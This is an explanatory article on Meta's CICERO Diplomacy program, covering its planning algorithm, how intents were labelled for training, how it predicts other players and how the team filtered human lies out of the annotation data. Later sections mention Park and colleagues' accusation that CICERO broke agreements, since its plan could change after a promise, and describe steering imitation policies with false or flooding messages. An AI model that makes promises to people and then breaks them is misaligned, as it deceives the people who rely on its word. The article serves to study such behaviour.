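# How CICERO used dialogue, human imitation and planned intents to keep its negotiation consistent with its moves

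## Diplomacy, and how CICERO connects talk to orders

CICERO is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy against people, negotiating with them in private written messages. The Diplomacy team at Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) announced it on 22 November 2022, released the code, and published the full account in *Science* that December. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in that paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, that CICERO scored more than double the human average over 40 anonymous league games.

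The best-known game programs before CICERO mastered chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent gains nothing. In Diplomacy, a player makes little progress without help from rivals and has to ask for it. A program therefore has to produce both messages and moves, and the two must agree, because an ally who hears one plan and then sees another will look for a different partner. CICERO works out a plan, writes its messages from that plan, and revises the plan as replies come in.

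### The rules

Seven players each run one European power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of these regions are supply centres, and players can keep as many armies and fleets in total as they have centres. A player who takes 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and in each turn the players talk and then submit orders. An *order* tells one unit to hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. An *action* is a player's full set of orders for the turn. All units have the same strength and there are no dice, so an army that attacks a single defender without support fails. For example, if Austria orders its army in Vienna into Bohemia, where there is one German army, the attack fails. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports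 the move, the attack has two units against one and the German army has to leave. The support order must name the exact move Austria makes, so it has no effect if Austria sends the Vienna army to Galicia instead.

Players negotiate privately in pairs, on any subject, and nothing they say is binding. All seven then submit their orders simultaneously. Italy must commit its army before it learns whether Austria did what it promised, and Germany never sees the conversation in which the two arranged the attack.

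Outright wins are uncommon. CICERO's games stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years, and a sum-of-squares rule then divided the score. If player *i* holds C_i centres, the player's share is

C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

Suppose the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. The squares of these numbers add up to 238, so the leader receives 100/238, or 42%. The player with five centres has half as many as the leader but receives a quarter of the leader's score, 25/238, or 10.5%. The seven shares always sum to one, so the average is exactly 1/7, about 14.3%, and a program that scores 14% has done no better than an average player.

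### Imitating people, and learning without them

A *policy* assigns a probability to each action a player might take. An *imitation policy* learns these probabilities from human games through behavioural cloning, which trains a model to give high probability to the actions people chose. In one opening position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, the imitation policy gives a probability of about 94% to England carrying an army to Norway, which follows naturally from England's first move.

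*Expected value* is the average score an action would bring, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose an attack leads to a 30% share of the game if an ally helps and 10% otherwise, and the ally helps six times in ten. The attack's expected value is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%, or 22%. A defensive action that guarantees 18% is therefore worse, unless the ally helps less than four times in ten.

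An imitation policy is brittle when it chooses the moves because it learns which messages and actions occur together in human games, not which causes the other. In the English position, Bakhtin and colleagues added one message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to carry its army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave 85% to Belgium. They hypothesize that people rarely write such thanks without an agreement, so the model treats the thanks as a sign of one, and a rival can steer it with a lie. The usual alternative is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. This works well in two-player games of pure conflict, but allies have to share conventions, and a program's copies can settle on ones that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and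 Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a self-play program free to invent its own signals would almost certainly not end up using English. The same problem occurs in no-press Diplomacy, the variant without messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA with no human data and seated it with six copies of SearchBot, an agent that draws on human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below the equal share, while a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also scored poorly, at 7.5% and 3.2%, when each faced six copies of the other. A possible reason is that allies must coordinate their support orders. They may do equally well whichever of them attacks and whichever supports, but both must choose the same arrangement.

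### Anchor and intent

CICERO's planning algorithm, piKL, balances imitating people against seeking a high score. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it and found that in no-press Diplomacy it predicted human actions as accurately as imitation did while playing much more strongly. Each player in the calculation seeks expected value but is penalised for straying from an *anchor policy*, an imitation policy used as a reference point. If people in a certain position support their neighbour nine times in ten, the algorithm will predict an attack on the neighbour only to the extent that the gain from attacking outweighs the penalty.

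The penalty depends on the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose the anchor, which reflects human habit, gives 90% to supporting and 10% to attacking. A policy with the same percentages has a divergence of zero. Shifting to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.04 in natural-log units, and reversing the anchor to 10% and 90% gives about 1.76, roughly forty times as much. A weight called the anchor strength, λ, sets how much the divergence counts against expected score.

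In the *Science* paper, an *intent* is a list of planned orders for the sender and recipient of a message, covering the current turn and a short stretch ahead. The language model receives this list as an instruction about what to discuss. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a French plan in which England supports France into Burgundy. Given this intent, the model might generate a message asking England whether it is willing to give that support.

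### Once round the loop

In *Science*, Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the design with an example in which CICERO plays Austria. CICERO proposes an alliance with Italy and asks Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks whether Austria would support its move into Bulgaria in return.

CICERO first uses an imitation policy to estimate what each of the seven players is likely to do, given the board, the recent orders and the message history. These estimates form the anchor. In human games, players who give an answer like Italy's tend to cooperate, so the anchor probably gives more weight to an Italian action that helps Austria into Bohemia. The message history includes only CICERO's own conversations, so if Italy is also arranging something with Russia, those messages are missing from it.

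Planning then refines the estimates. According to the DORA paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions in a turn, so the algorithm works with a shortlist for each player. It repeatedly combines actions from the shortlists, simulates the resulting board, and uses a *value model*, a network that estimates every player's expected final score from a position. Actions with a good expected score for their player become more probable, as far as the anchor penalty allows. Planning produces a predicted policy for each of the other six players and one intended action for CICERO. The designers had it return a single action for CICERO so that the program would not talk about one action and play another.

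CICERO's intended action becomes its half of the intent for the current turn. For Italy's half, the program considers actions that Italy is likely to take and that a human might plausibly bring up at this point, and picks the one with the highest expected value for CICERO. An imitation model fills in the orders for later turns. In the example, the intent is for Austria to move from Vienna to Bohemia and for Italy to support that move from Tyrolia.

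Next the message model writes several candidate replies. It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy. Filters discard candidates that are nonsensical, clash with the intent or would harm CICERO's position. In the example, the message that passes the filters accepts Italy's request and adds that Austria has ordered its unit in Serbia to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria.

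That message is now part of the history, so the anchor changes and CICERO plans again. In principle, it recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. But the league games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. To keep up, CICERO reused an intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had come in, and a separate machine handled the conversation with each recipient. A message to Italy might therefore not take into account what Russia had just written.

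When time runs out, CICERO plays its most recently computed action. This action matches the plan behind an earlier message only if no later round of planning has changed that plan. Austria's assurance about Bulgaria may match its planned orders when sent but not three minutes later, after a tempting offer from Turkey. The assurance still somewhat influences the final choice, because it remains in the history used to compute the anchor.

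### Which parts receive the messages

Only some of CICERO's models take the conversation as input.

| Part | Input includes messages? | Job during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue-conditional imitation policy | Yes | Supplies the anchor for planning |
| Message model | Yes | Writes candidate messages from the history, the board and an intent |
| Imitation intent model | Yes | Estimates which actions a human's next message would be about |
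| Value model | No | Estimates each player's expected final score |
| Self-play policy | No | Suggests further actions, and stands in for players outside the pair under study |

The team trained the value model and the self-play policy through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, as in planning. They left conversation out of this training because simulating it over so many games would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The training still reflects some of the effects of conversation, because people who make private deals coordinate their moves, and the human data include those moves even when the model has no access to the deals.

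This valuation doesn't account for the state of a relationship. Two games with identical boards and identical recent orders receive the same valuation, even if France and England have exchanged friendly messages for years in one and insults in the other. Goodwill can affect CICERO's plan by changing the probabilities it assigns to this turn's actions, but CICERO cannot value a position more highly on the grounds that a neighbour will remember a favour. Bakhtin and colleagues list as a limitation that the system did not model how its dialogue might affect relations over the course of a game.

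The anchor is an input to planning, while the intent is chosen from the output. They are easy to confuse because both concern the actions of CICERO and its partner, and both change when a message arrives. The anchor is a probability distribution over many actions, predicting what people would probably do after a conversation like this one. The planning algorithm weighs those probabilities against expected score, and CICERO then chooses an intent, which for the current turn specifies one action for each of the two players. The message model is conditioned on the intent and never on the anchor.

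Russia's false thanks to England show how planning differs from imitation. The message would push the anchor towards Belgium, just as it pushed the imitation policy. CICERO would then compare the expected values of Belgium and Norway. If Norway were clearly better for England, CICERO could keep it as its intended action and base its next message to Russia on that intent. Bakhtin and colleagues state that planning eliminates the weakness, but they give no percentages for the same position after planning.

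## Labelling human messages with intents: an exchange about Belgium and Holland

CICERO's message model writes from an intent, the plan behind a message. The human messages it learned from came from the website webDiplomacy, which kept what players wrote and the orders they submitted at the end of each turn, but not the intent behind each message. So to train the message model, Bakhtin and colleagues used another model to label each of almost 13 million messages with an intent.

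A short exchange illustrates the method. England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has a unit in Belgium. England asks whether France wants the fleet to support Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. When the turn ends, the French unit moves to Holland with the fleet's support.

### Why the moves played are poor labels

The simplest method, copying the orders that the two players finally submitted, works for England's last message, because England did what it promised, but fails for its opening question. That question offers to help the French unit defend Belgium, and such support does nothing for a unit that is leaving. The method would label the question with a move to Holland that England had not yet heard about, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn that a plan about Holland can lead to a question about Belgium.

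Lies cause a similar problem. Suppose England had made the same promise and then sent its own fleet into Holland. The two units would have arrived with equal strength, so neither would have got in. The copied orders would now pair a promise of support with a plan to break it. A model that had learned this pairing might, when given a plan to enter Holland during a game, offer to support France there, because some people made such offers before moving in themselves. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, says in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model "needed to overcome the density of human lying in the training data".

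Bakhtin and colleagues therefore define the intent of a message as the actions that its sender and recipient are most likely to take if no further dialogue follows. The intent of England's question is that the fleet supports Belgium and the French unit stays there. The intent of England's last message is that the French unit moves to Holland and the fleet supports the move. France's reply to the question changed the plan, but it doesn't affect the question's label.

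The definition alone does not deal with lies, since an obvious liar's most likely action is the betrayal. But the team wanted each label to reflect the content of its message, so a false promise of support should be labelled "support". The intent of a human message is therefore distinct from the writer's private plan. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a later study of CICERO's play, separates the two by recording what a player planned before talking, what a message commits the player to, and what the player finally ordered. CICERO's training labels are closest to the commitment in the message.

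The team also considered labels that would cover the actions of third parties, the tone of a message, or only some of a player's orders. They decided against these because such labels are harder to annotate, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the message model combinations unlike anything in its training data.

### Finding the turns with lies

The annotation model predicts what players will do after a conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues started from BART-large, a general-purpose language model, and trained it first to predict Diplomacy messages and then to predict the orders people had actually submitted. The model takes in a text containing the board, recent orders, the messages, the game settings and the player's rating, and it outputs a player's orders as text.

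These orders include betrayals. A model trained on all of them might learn to predict an attack after a friendly message, especially in positions where attacking would benefit the player, and it would then label some friendly messages with attacks. The team therefore wanted to train it on a "truthful" subset of turns, in which players' orders probably matched what they had said.

Nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy games. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had collected such marks for a much smaller set of games by asking senders to say whether each message was a lie and recipients to say whether they suspected one. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used the complaints that tend to follow a lie. If England breaks its promise about Holland, France is more likely than usual to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". A message model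 trained without intents can estimate how likely such a complaint is. The lie score of a turn is

L(s_t, D_t) = max over i, j of Σ_{m ∈ M} P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t).

Here D_t is the dialogue of turn t, s_{t+1} is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, and M is a set of complaints written in advance. P_{i→j}(m | …) is the probability that player i would send complaint m to player j. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the complaints for each pair of players and takes the highest total. Suppose M contains two complaints, and after the broken promise France would send them to England with probabilities of 0.4% and 0.2%. The total for this pair is 0.6%, which is the score of the turn if no other pair has a higher total.

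The method works even if France doesn't complain, because the score depends only on how likely a complaint would have been. It also needs no examples of messages marked as lies. The team ranked the turns by score and dropped the highest 5% from the annotation model's training data. The 5% is a cut-off, so it is poor evidence of how often people lie in Diplomacy.

The score will miss some lies, because a player who never notices a lie has no reason to complain about it. It will also catch some honest turns, because a player may complain when an ally honestly changes plans. Detecting lies in Diplomacy remained difficult with later language models. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model asked to judge messages flagged many true ones as deceptive. They got higher precision by extracting players' proposals and estimating what each was worth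 to the players. A rough filter is still enough for the annotation model, which has to learn what usually follows a promise of support. Some remaining lies will not change what it learns if most people who promise support then give it.

### From a message to its label

To label England's opening question, the team gave the annotation model only the conversation up to and including that question, so France's reply about Holland could not influence the label.

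A conversation cut off at an unanswered question doesn't show whether France accepted the offer, so the most likely outcome might be that each player does something unrelated. The team therefore added two invented messages after the question, one from England to France and one from France to England, both reading "I've entered those orders." The players now seemed to have agreed on England's offer. The model predicted that the fleet would support Belgium and that the French unit would hold, and these orders became the label.

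The trick relies on the same weakness that let Russia steer the imitation policy towards Belgium with false thanks. The weakness is useful here because the aim is to find out what the message proposes.

The annotation model made separate predictions for the sender and the recipient, using different parts of the message history:

| Whose orders | Messages given to the annotation model |
|---|---|
| England, the sender | Everything England had sent or received, in all its conversations, up to the question |
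| France, the recipient | Only the messages between England and France, up to the question |

Both histories ended with the two invented messages. England's history kept its other conversations because they help to predict the rest of its orders. If England has just arranged something with Germany in Denmark, for instance, that arrangement is part of its plan when it writes to France. For France, the team left out all other conversations to signal to the model that France was coordinating only with England. If the history had included a secret promise from France to Germany to attack the North Sea, the model might have predicted that attack, and England's friendly offer would have carried a label that England could not have intended. The restriction also means that the label depends only on messages England had seen when it wrote.

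A label covers far more than the message mentions. In an example that Bakhtin and colleagues constructed to show the format, Turkey asks Austria to support its fleet into the Ionian Sea, because Turkey cannot allow Italy in the Aegean. The label lists five Austrian and four Turkish orders for the current turn. Only the Turkish fleet's move from the Aegean and the support from an Austrian fleet in Greece concern this request. The label also includes a new Austrian army in Trieste that winter and a full set of orders for the following spring. The annotation model used the board and the earlier conversation to fill in everything beyond the request.

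### How well the labels matched

To test the labels, the team took 194 messages and wrote down by hand the orders that each one expressed. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", they wrote that the army in Munich moves to Burgundy. They then counted how often the model's prediction contained the orders in the hand-written label. The results were as follows, with each change added to the ones above it.

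| Version of the annotation model | Predictions containing the labelled orders | Approximate number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | 45 |
| Trained first to predict Diplomacy messages | 87% | 25 |
| With the two invented messages of agreement | 93% | 14 |
| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% | 6 |

The largest gain came from training the model on Diplomacy messages before training it on orders. Removing the turns with high lie scores raised the match rate by four percentage points, or about eight messages, but the model already matched 93% of the test messages without this step. The base model's 77% does not show how accurate labels copied from the moves played would have been, because the base model also predicted orders from dialogue.

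The 97% is based on 194 messages, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 93% to 99%. Members of the team wrote the test labels. People labelled intents only for this test set, and the annotation model labelled the rest, although Vice describes CICERO's training material as labelled by human hands. The measure also counts a prediction as correct if it contains the expressed orders, even if its other orders are wrong. A label for England's question would count as correct if it had the right orders for the North Sea and Belgium but a poor guess about England's other units.

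Many Diplomacy messages express no orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 utterances from human games and found no intended move in 4,412 of them, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Only 598 contained complete information. The remaining 3,868 left something out, such as the type or location of a unit, or expressed agreement without repeating what the agreement was. England's last message is incomplete in this way because it promises to support France "in" without naming Holland. The annotation model could supply the destination from France's reply. But when an utterance contains no move, its label can't be checked against its words, and the 97% figure is little evidence of how good such labels are.

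### Training the message model

Once every message had a label, the team trained the message model. They started from R2C2, a language model already trained to reconstruct damaged passages of internet text. The webDiplomacy data covered 125,261 games, of which 40,408 had dialogue. Those games contained 12,901,662 messages, about 319 per game. The team set aside 20,563 messages for validation and trained on the rest.

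For England's last message, the model receives the conversation up to France's reply, the board, the recent orders, the sender's rating and the label. It has to predict what England wrote. The training objective is to minimise

L = − Σ_k log p_θ(y_k | x, y_{<k}, z),

where y_k is the k-th token of the message (a token is a word or part of one), y_{<k} is the part of the message before it, x is the conversation and game information, z is the intent, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token that the person wrote. Suppose the next word in England's message is "support". If the model gives it a probability of 20%, that word adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. At 60% it adds only about 0.51. The label says that the fleet supports the move to Holland, so using the label helps the model to raise this probability.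 A label that said the fleet was attacking Holland would be misleading here, and over many such examples the model would learn to rely less on its labels or to pair attacks with promises.

Only the annotation model's training data was restricted to the truthful subset. The annotation model then labelled every message for the message model, including the lies. If England's promise was false, it stayed in the data, labelled with the intent to support the move. The message model could therefore learn from the wording of a lie without learning to use that wording when the plan is to attack.

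Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect of the labels with *perplexity*, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices for the next token. On the validation messages, a model given only the dialogue had a perplexity of 8.02. Adding the game information reduced it to 7.94, and adding intents reduced it to 7.70. Some improvement was to be expected, because the annotation model produces each label after reading the message that the message model has to predict. The result still shows that the message model used the labels, which it must do for a change of intent to change what it writes. The sender's rating, from 1 to 5, also works as a control. In games, CICERO always set its own rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

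### What people would talk about next

The team used the same labels to train the imitation intent model, which has the same architecture as the annotation model. The annotation model identifies which orders England's last message expresses, whereas the imitation intent model receives the conversation only up to France's reply and estimates which orders England's next message will be about. It might give a high probability to supporting the move to Holland and a lower one to keeping France out.

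Together, the imitation intent model and the message model can imitate a human player's messages:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

The imitation intent model gives P(z | x), the probability that a person in this situation would write about plan z. The message model gives P(y | x, z), the probability of each wording given the situation and the plan. Drawing a plan from the first distribution and then a message from the second produces the kind of message a person might have sent. Because the two models are separate, CICERO can replace the human choice of plan with its own and still use the message model for the wording. CICERO does not use the annotation model in live games.

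### What the truthful subset did not train

CICERO's anchor policy is a separate model that also predicts orders from dialogue, and the team trained it in much the same way as the annotation model. However, Bakhtin and colleagues mention no truthful filter in their account of its training. A filter would have made the anchor less useful for planning. Some French players who announce a move to Holland do something else, and CICERO needs to allow for that when it decides where to send its fleet. An anchor trained only on turns in which people kept their word would overestimate how often they do.

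The planner learned nothing from the labels about keeping promises. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) accuse CICERO of breaking its agreements, and note that the team trained it to send messages reflecting the actions it expected to take. If CICERO played England, such training could make its message match its plan when it wrote the message, but would not commit it to that plan for the rest of the turn.

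## Predicting the other player: France offers England a truce

Before CICERO can choose orders or write about them, it must estimate what each other player will do. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, is at war with England. An English fleet is in the English Channel, French armies are in Kiel and Holland, and a French fleet is within reach of Edinburgh. Both countries would do better if they stopped fighting. CICERO messages England to suggest a truce, so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy.

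The team compared several possible replies on the same board. In one, England agrees to leave the Channel if the French fleet heads back to the North Atlantic. CICERO then predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will retreat to the North Sea. It plans to withdraw its own fleet as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast. In another, England answers that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted not to attack again. CICERO now predicts an English attack with a probability of about 90%, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast. (The team also tried a reply in which England demands too much, which matters mainly for how CICERO chooses its own orders.)

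The value model does not take messages as input, so it gives a given combination of orders the same expected scores after either reply. The difference between the two predictions must therefore come from the anchor policy.

### From the reply to the anchor

The model that supplies the anchor predicts all seven players' orders from one player's point of view. From France's point of view, it has to predict England's orders from what England has told France, without access to England's conversations with Germany or Russia. CICERO also has no access to other players' private conversations during a game.

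England's acceptance becomes part of the message history. In human games, players who accept a truce and name the sea they will leave presumably leave it more often than players who refuse, so the model assigns a higher probability to the move from the Channel to the North Sea. An accusation would instead raise the probability of an attack. The reply also changes the anchor for France, because a player is more likely to withdraw after receiving an acceptance than after an accusation. Planning uses both anchors. Bakhtin and colleagues report only the probabilities after planning, so their example does not show how much of the 85% was already in the anchor.

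Planning uses a shortlist of 35 actions for each player. The program first samples 30 actions from the dialogue-conditional imitation policy. It then samples up to 1,024 more from the self-play policy, which takes much less computation but does not use messages as input, and keeps the 30 most likely under that policy. The dialogue-conditional policy scores all 60, and the program keeps the 35 with the highest scores, along with their relative probabilities.

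The self-play policy is meant to add strong actions that people seldom play. But the anchor determines the final ranking, so an attack that people rarely make after a friendly exchange could be dropped from the list, and planning could not then predict it. In the league games, if CICERO had already sent a message that turn and a reply arrived, it kept its existing list, sampled ten more actions for itself and for each player who had written since, and rescored everything.

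### Weighing habit against gain

piKL assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy π_i to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_−i stands for the policies of the other players, u_i is player *i*'s expected score according to the value model, and τ_i is the player's anchor policy. The KL divergence is

D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i) = Σ_a π_i(a) ln[π_i(a) / τ_i(a)].

Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, and let Q(a) be the expected score of action *a*. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This means that Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] must have the same value for every action, which gives

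π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to one. The formula starts from the anchor's probability for an action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the expected score. For two actions, it becomes

π(attack) / π(retreat) = [τ(attack) / τ(retreat)] × exp([Q(attack) − Q(retreat)] / λ).

The anchor strength λ is therefore measured in units of score. If attacking scores exactly λ more than retreating, the odds of an attack are about 2.72 times what the anchor alone would give.

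In a game, Q depends on what the other player does. Suppose that attacking from the Channel brings England 0.04 more than retreating if the French fleet withdraws, and 0.01 less if it stays. If France withdraws six times in ten, the advantage of attacking is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.02. If France withdraws only twice in ten, the advantage is zero. France's best action depends on England's in the same way.

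piKL deals with this by repetition. In iteration *t* it estimates Q from the policies computed so far, applies the formula above to obtain a new policy π_Δ^t for each player, and adds that policy to a running average:

π^t = ((t − 1)/t) π^(t−1) + (1/t) π_Δ^t.

In the tenth iteration, the new policy gets a weight of one tenth and the average of the previous nine gets nine tenths. Every iteration therefore counts equally, so one unusual result late in the calculation makes little difference. CICERO's version also included a small extra term, which shrank over the iterations and slightly weakened the effect of both the anchor and the score. Bakhtin and colleagues report that leaving it out does not seem to change performance much.

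### A promise worth breaking

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from CICERO. England has promised to retreat. The anchor assigns a probability of 90% to the retreat and 10% to an attack, but attacking would bring England 0.02 more, a modest gain compared with the average share of 0.143. Q stays fixed throughout.

Whether piKL predicts a retreat depends on λ. In the anchor, the odds are nine to one in favour of retreating. If λ is below about 0.009, a gain of 0.02 from attacking is enough to make an attack more likely than a retreat. At λ = 0.3, the gain would have to be about 0.66, nearly two thirds of the points in the whole game.

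Nobody knows in advance which λ describes a particular opponent, so CICERO uses DiL-piKL, which draws a λ for each player in every iteration. CICERO's six values are equally likely and run from 0.001 to 0.3, each about 3.13 times the one before. In the example, these values give the following predictions.

| Anchor strength λ | Factor by which the gain multiplies the odds of an attack | Predicted retreat |
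|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 485 million | almost 0% |
| 0.00313 | about 597 | 1.5% |
| 0.00979 | 7.7 | 53.9% |
| 0.0306 | 1.9 | 82.4% |
| 0.0959 | 1.2 | 88.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 89.4% |
| Average of the six | | 52.5% |

Bakhtin and colleagues, in their paper on no-press Diplomacy, suggest treating each value of λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ does what people usually do after such a conversation, while one with a λ of 0.001 will break a promise for almost any gain. The 52.5% is a forecast for an England whose type is unknown. Three of the six types very probably retreat, two almost certainly attack, and one could do either.

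In the same calculation, if attacking and retreating are worth the same to England, the predicted chance of a retreat stays at the anchor's 90% for every value of λ. If keeping the promise is worth 0.02 more than breaking it, the average prediction rises to 96%. If a hostile reply from England lowers the anchor's probability of a retreat to 10%, and attacking is again worth 0.02 more, the average prediction falls to 4%. The 85% in the truce example would fit a promise that England had little reason to break, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe the truce as good for both sides.

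CICERO adjusts the six values to the position. It multiplies them all by

(1/0.05) × √(Var_i + 0.01²),

where Var_i measures how much player *i*'s expected score varies over 100 simulated continuations up to the next round of negotiation. A standard deviation of 0.05, which is typical at the start of a game, leaves the values almost unchanged. A standard deviation of 0.10 roughly doubles them, and in a position where nothing much can happen they shrink to about a fifth. Doubling them in the example raises the predicted retreat from 53% to 61%. The team had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a small difference in value when the outcomes vary widely, and the adjustment reflects this. It is an impression rather than a measured result.

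On the first turn, CICERO multiplies all the values by another factor of ten. Applied to the original six values, this would raise the prediction in the example to 82%. This is meant to make both the predictions and CICERO's own play cover the variety of openings that people use, even if the value model scores some of them slightly higher.

### Evidence from games without messages

The method assumes that people act partly from habit and partly for gain. Jacob and colleagues tested a closely related assumption in chess by combining imitation models with a search that favours good moves but stays near the imitation policy. For players rated about 1100, the imitation model alone predicted 51.1% of moves, and the best search setting raised this to 51.3%. For players rated about 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Search improved the predictions more for the stronger players, who probably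 calculate further ahead. With the weakest pull towards imitation that the team tried, accuracy fell below that of imitation alone, to 47.4% for the weaker group and 52.4% for the stronger one.

These gains are small, and they come from chess, where players don't make promises to each other. Still, the results support a setting between pure habit and pure calculation. They also suggest that the best setting varies from player to player, which a single λ can't account for.

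DiL-piKL comes from no-press Diplomacy, where Bakhtin and colleagues used it to build an agent called Diplodocus. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and these scored 27% and 26%. An agent called BRBot, which had learned to play against opponents who simply imitate people, scored 23%. Each agent played 50 games and the standard errors were about four percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. The gap was much wider in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to DiL-piKL accounting for people's avoidance of very bad actions, which a model of pure imitators does not. But Diplodocus also differed from BRBot in how it was trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction method.

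DiL-piKL also has mathematical guarantees, but they are weaker for Diplomacy than for chess. In two-player zero-sum games, its policies converge to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy once the anchor penalty is included. France and England are not in such a game, since a truce can benefit both at the expense of Russia or Italy. With any number of players, though, each player's average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight still shrinks as the iterations continue.

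### One pair at a time

Diplodocus ran DiL-piKL for all seven players at once. This works when nobody can talk, because every player has the same information. In the full game, predictions of a player's moves would reflect private messages that player has not read. If England privately promises France to leave the Channel and turn on Russia, a single calculation for all seven could predict that Russia will prepare for the attack, even though Russia has not seen the message. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Italy and Austria discussing a move to Venice, which France should not be able to adjust to.

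CICERO therefore makes six separate predictions, one for each other player. To predict England, it computes anchors for France and England from the conversation between the two. To predict Russia, it computes anchors for France and Russia from theirs, and the truce with England plays no part in them. Each run has 256 iterations. An iteration of the run for England goes as follows:

1. The program draws a λ for France and a λ for England, and computes a policy for each with the piKL formula.
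2. It samples one French action and one English action from those policies.
3. The self-play policy supplies actions for the other five players, given the two already chosen.
4. The program simulates the turn, and the value model estimates the scores of France and England on the resulting board. These estimates update Q for both.

CICERO draws France's λ from the same six values as England's, even though it is playing France and its own way of choosing orders is fixed, because England does not know how this France plays. The run therefore predicts how England would respond to a France that might be habitual or opportunistic.

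The five remaining players may also have private agreements. In another of the team's examples, Germany has privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. CICERO, playing a different country, cannot know which, but it should still expect the German support to match the French move. If it sampled the two actions independently, it would often predict that Germany would support a move to Ruhr while France moved to Munich. The self-play policy, which reflects the coordinated moves in human games, produces several players' actions jointly and so can keep them consistent. The six predictions are still separate when the runs finish, and CICERO has to combine them before it chooses its own orders.

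One drawback of pairwise prediction is that a true warning about a third player cannot improve CICERO's prediction of that player. Human players trade such information all the time. Suppose England writes to France that Russia is about to attack Germany. This message belongs to the conversation between England and France, so it should have no effect on the anchor in the run for Russia. The same separation prevents a false rumour about Russia from distorting CICERO's prediction of Russia in this way.

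### Why friendly talk misleads an imitation policy

If CICERO had used the anchor itself as its prediction, it would have had no defence against tricks like Russia's false thanks to England. In human games, an agreement tends to cause both the thanks and the convoy, but an imitation policy learns only that the two go together.

CICERO's own messages can cause the same error without anyone lying. Suppose people mostly offer to end a fight when relations have already started to improve. An imitation policy would then predict a friendlier England after France's offer. But CICERO made the offer because its planning favoured a truce, so the offer is weaker evidence about England than the same words from a person would be.

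Simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the effect is large. When one imitation agent played against six other imitation agents and sent about four times as many messages as usual, its average score rose from 14.3% to 23.6%. Against six copies of CICERO, the same change raised an imitation agent's score only from 4.5% to 4.8%, which is within the margin of error. According to the team, imitation agents learn to associate receiving many friendly messages from a player with acting friendly towards that player, which a talkative opponent can exploit.

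Planning leaves the false link in the anchor but limits the damage, because each action's expected score counts for or against it regardless of what anyone has said. Players with a low λ in the mixture depend almost entirely on those scores. Planning helps most when the action wrongly inferred from the message would greatly lower its player's expected score. If the action would not lower that score, planning does not correct the anchor's error, which passes into the prediction unchanged.

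### The missing lie detector

Deception is common in Diplomacy, yet CICERO has no component that classifies an incoming message as true or false. The lie score based on later complaints served only to select training data. One could object that such a program will believe anyone who sounds sincere.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO predicts the other player's orders directly. The anchor reflects what people did after similar messages, including when they lied, and piKL then adjusts the prediction according to whether the player would benefit from doing something else. In the example with the 90% anchor, the predicted chance that the player would keep the same promise was 96% when the player benefited from keeping it, 90% when it made no difference, and 53% when the player gained by breaking it. For planning, this is arguably more useful than a verdict on sincerity, because France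 needs to know whether the English fleet will leave the Channel, and the danger is the same whether England lied from the start or honestly changed its mind.

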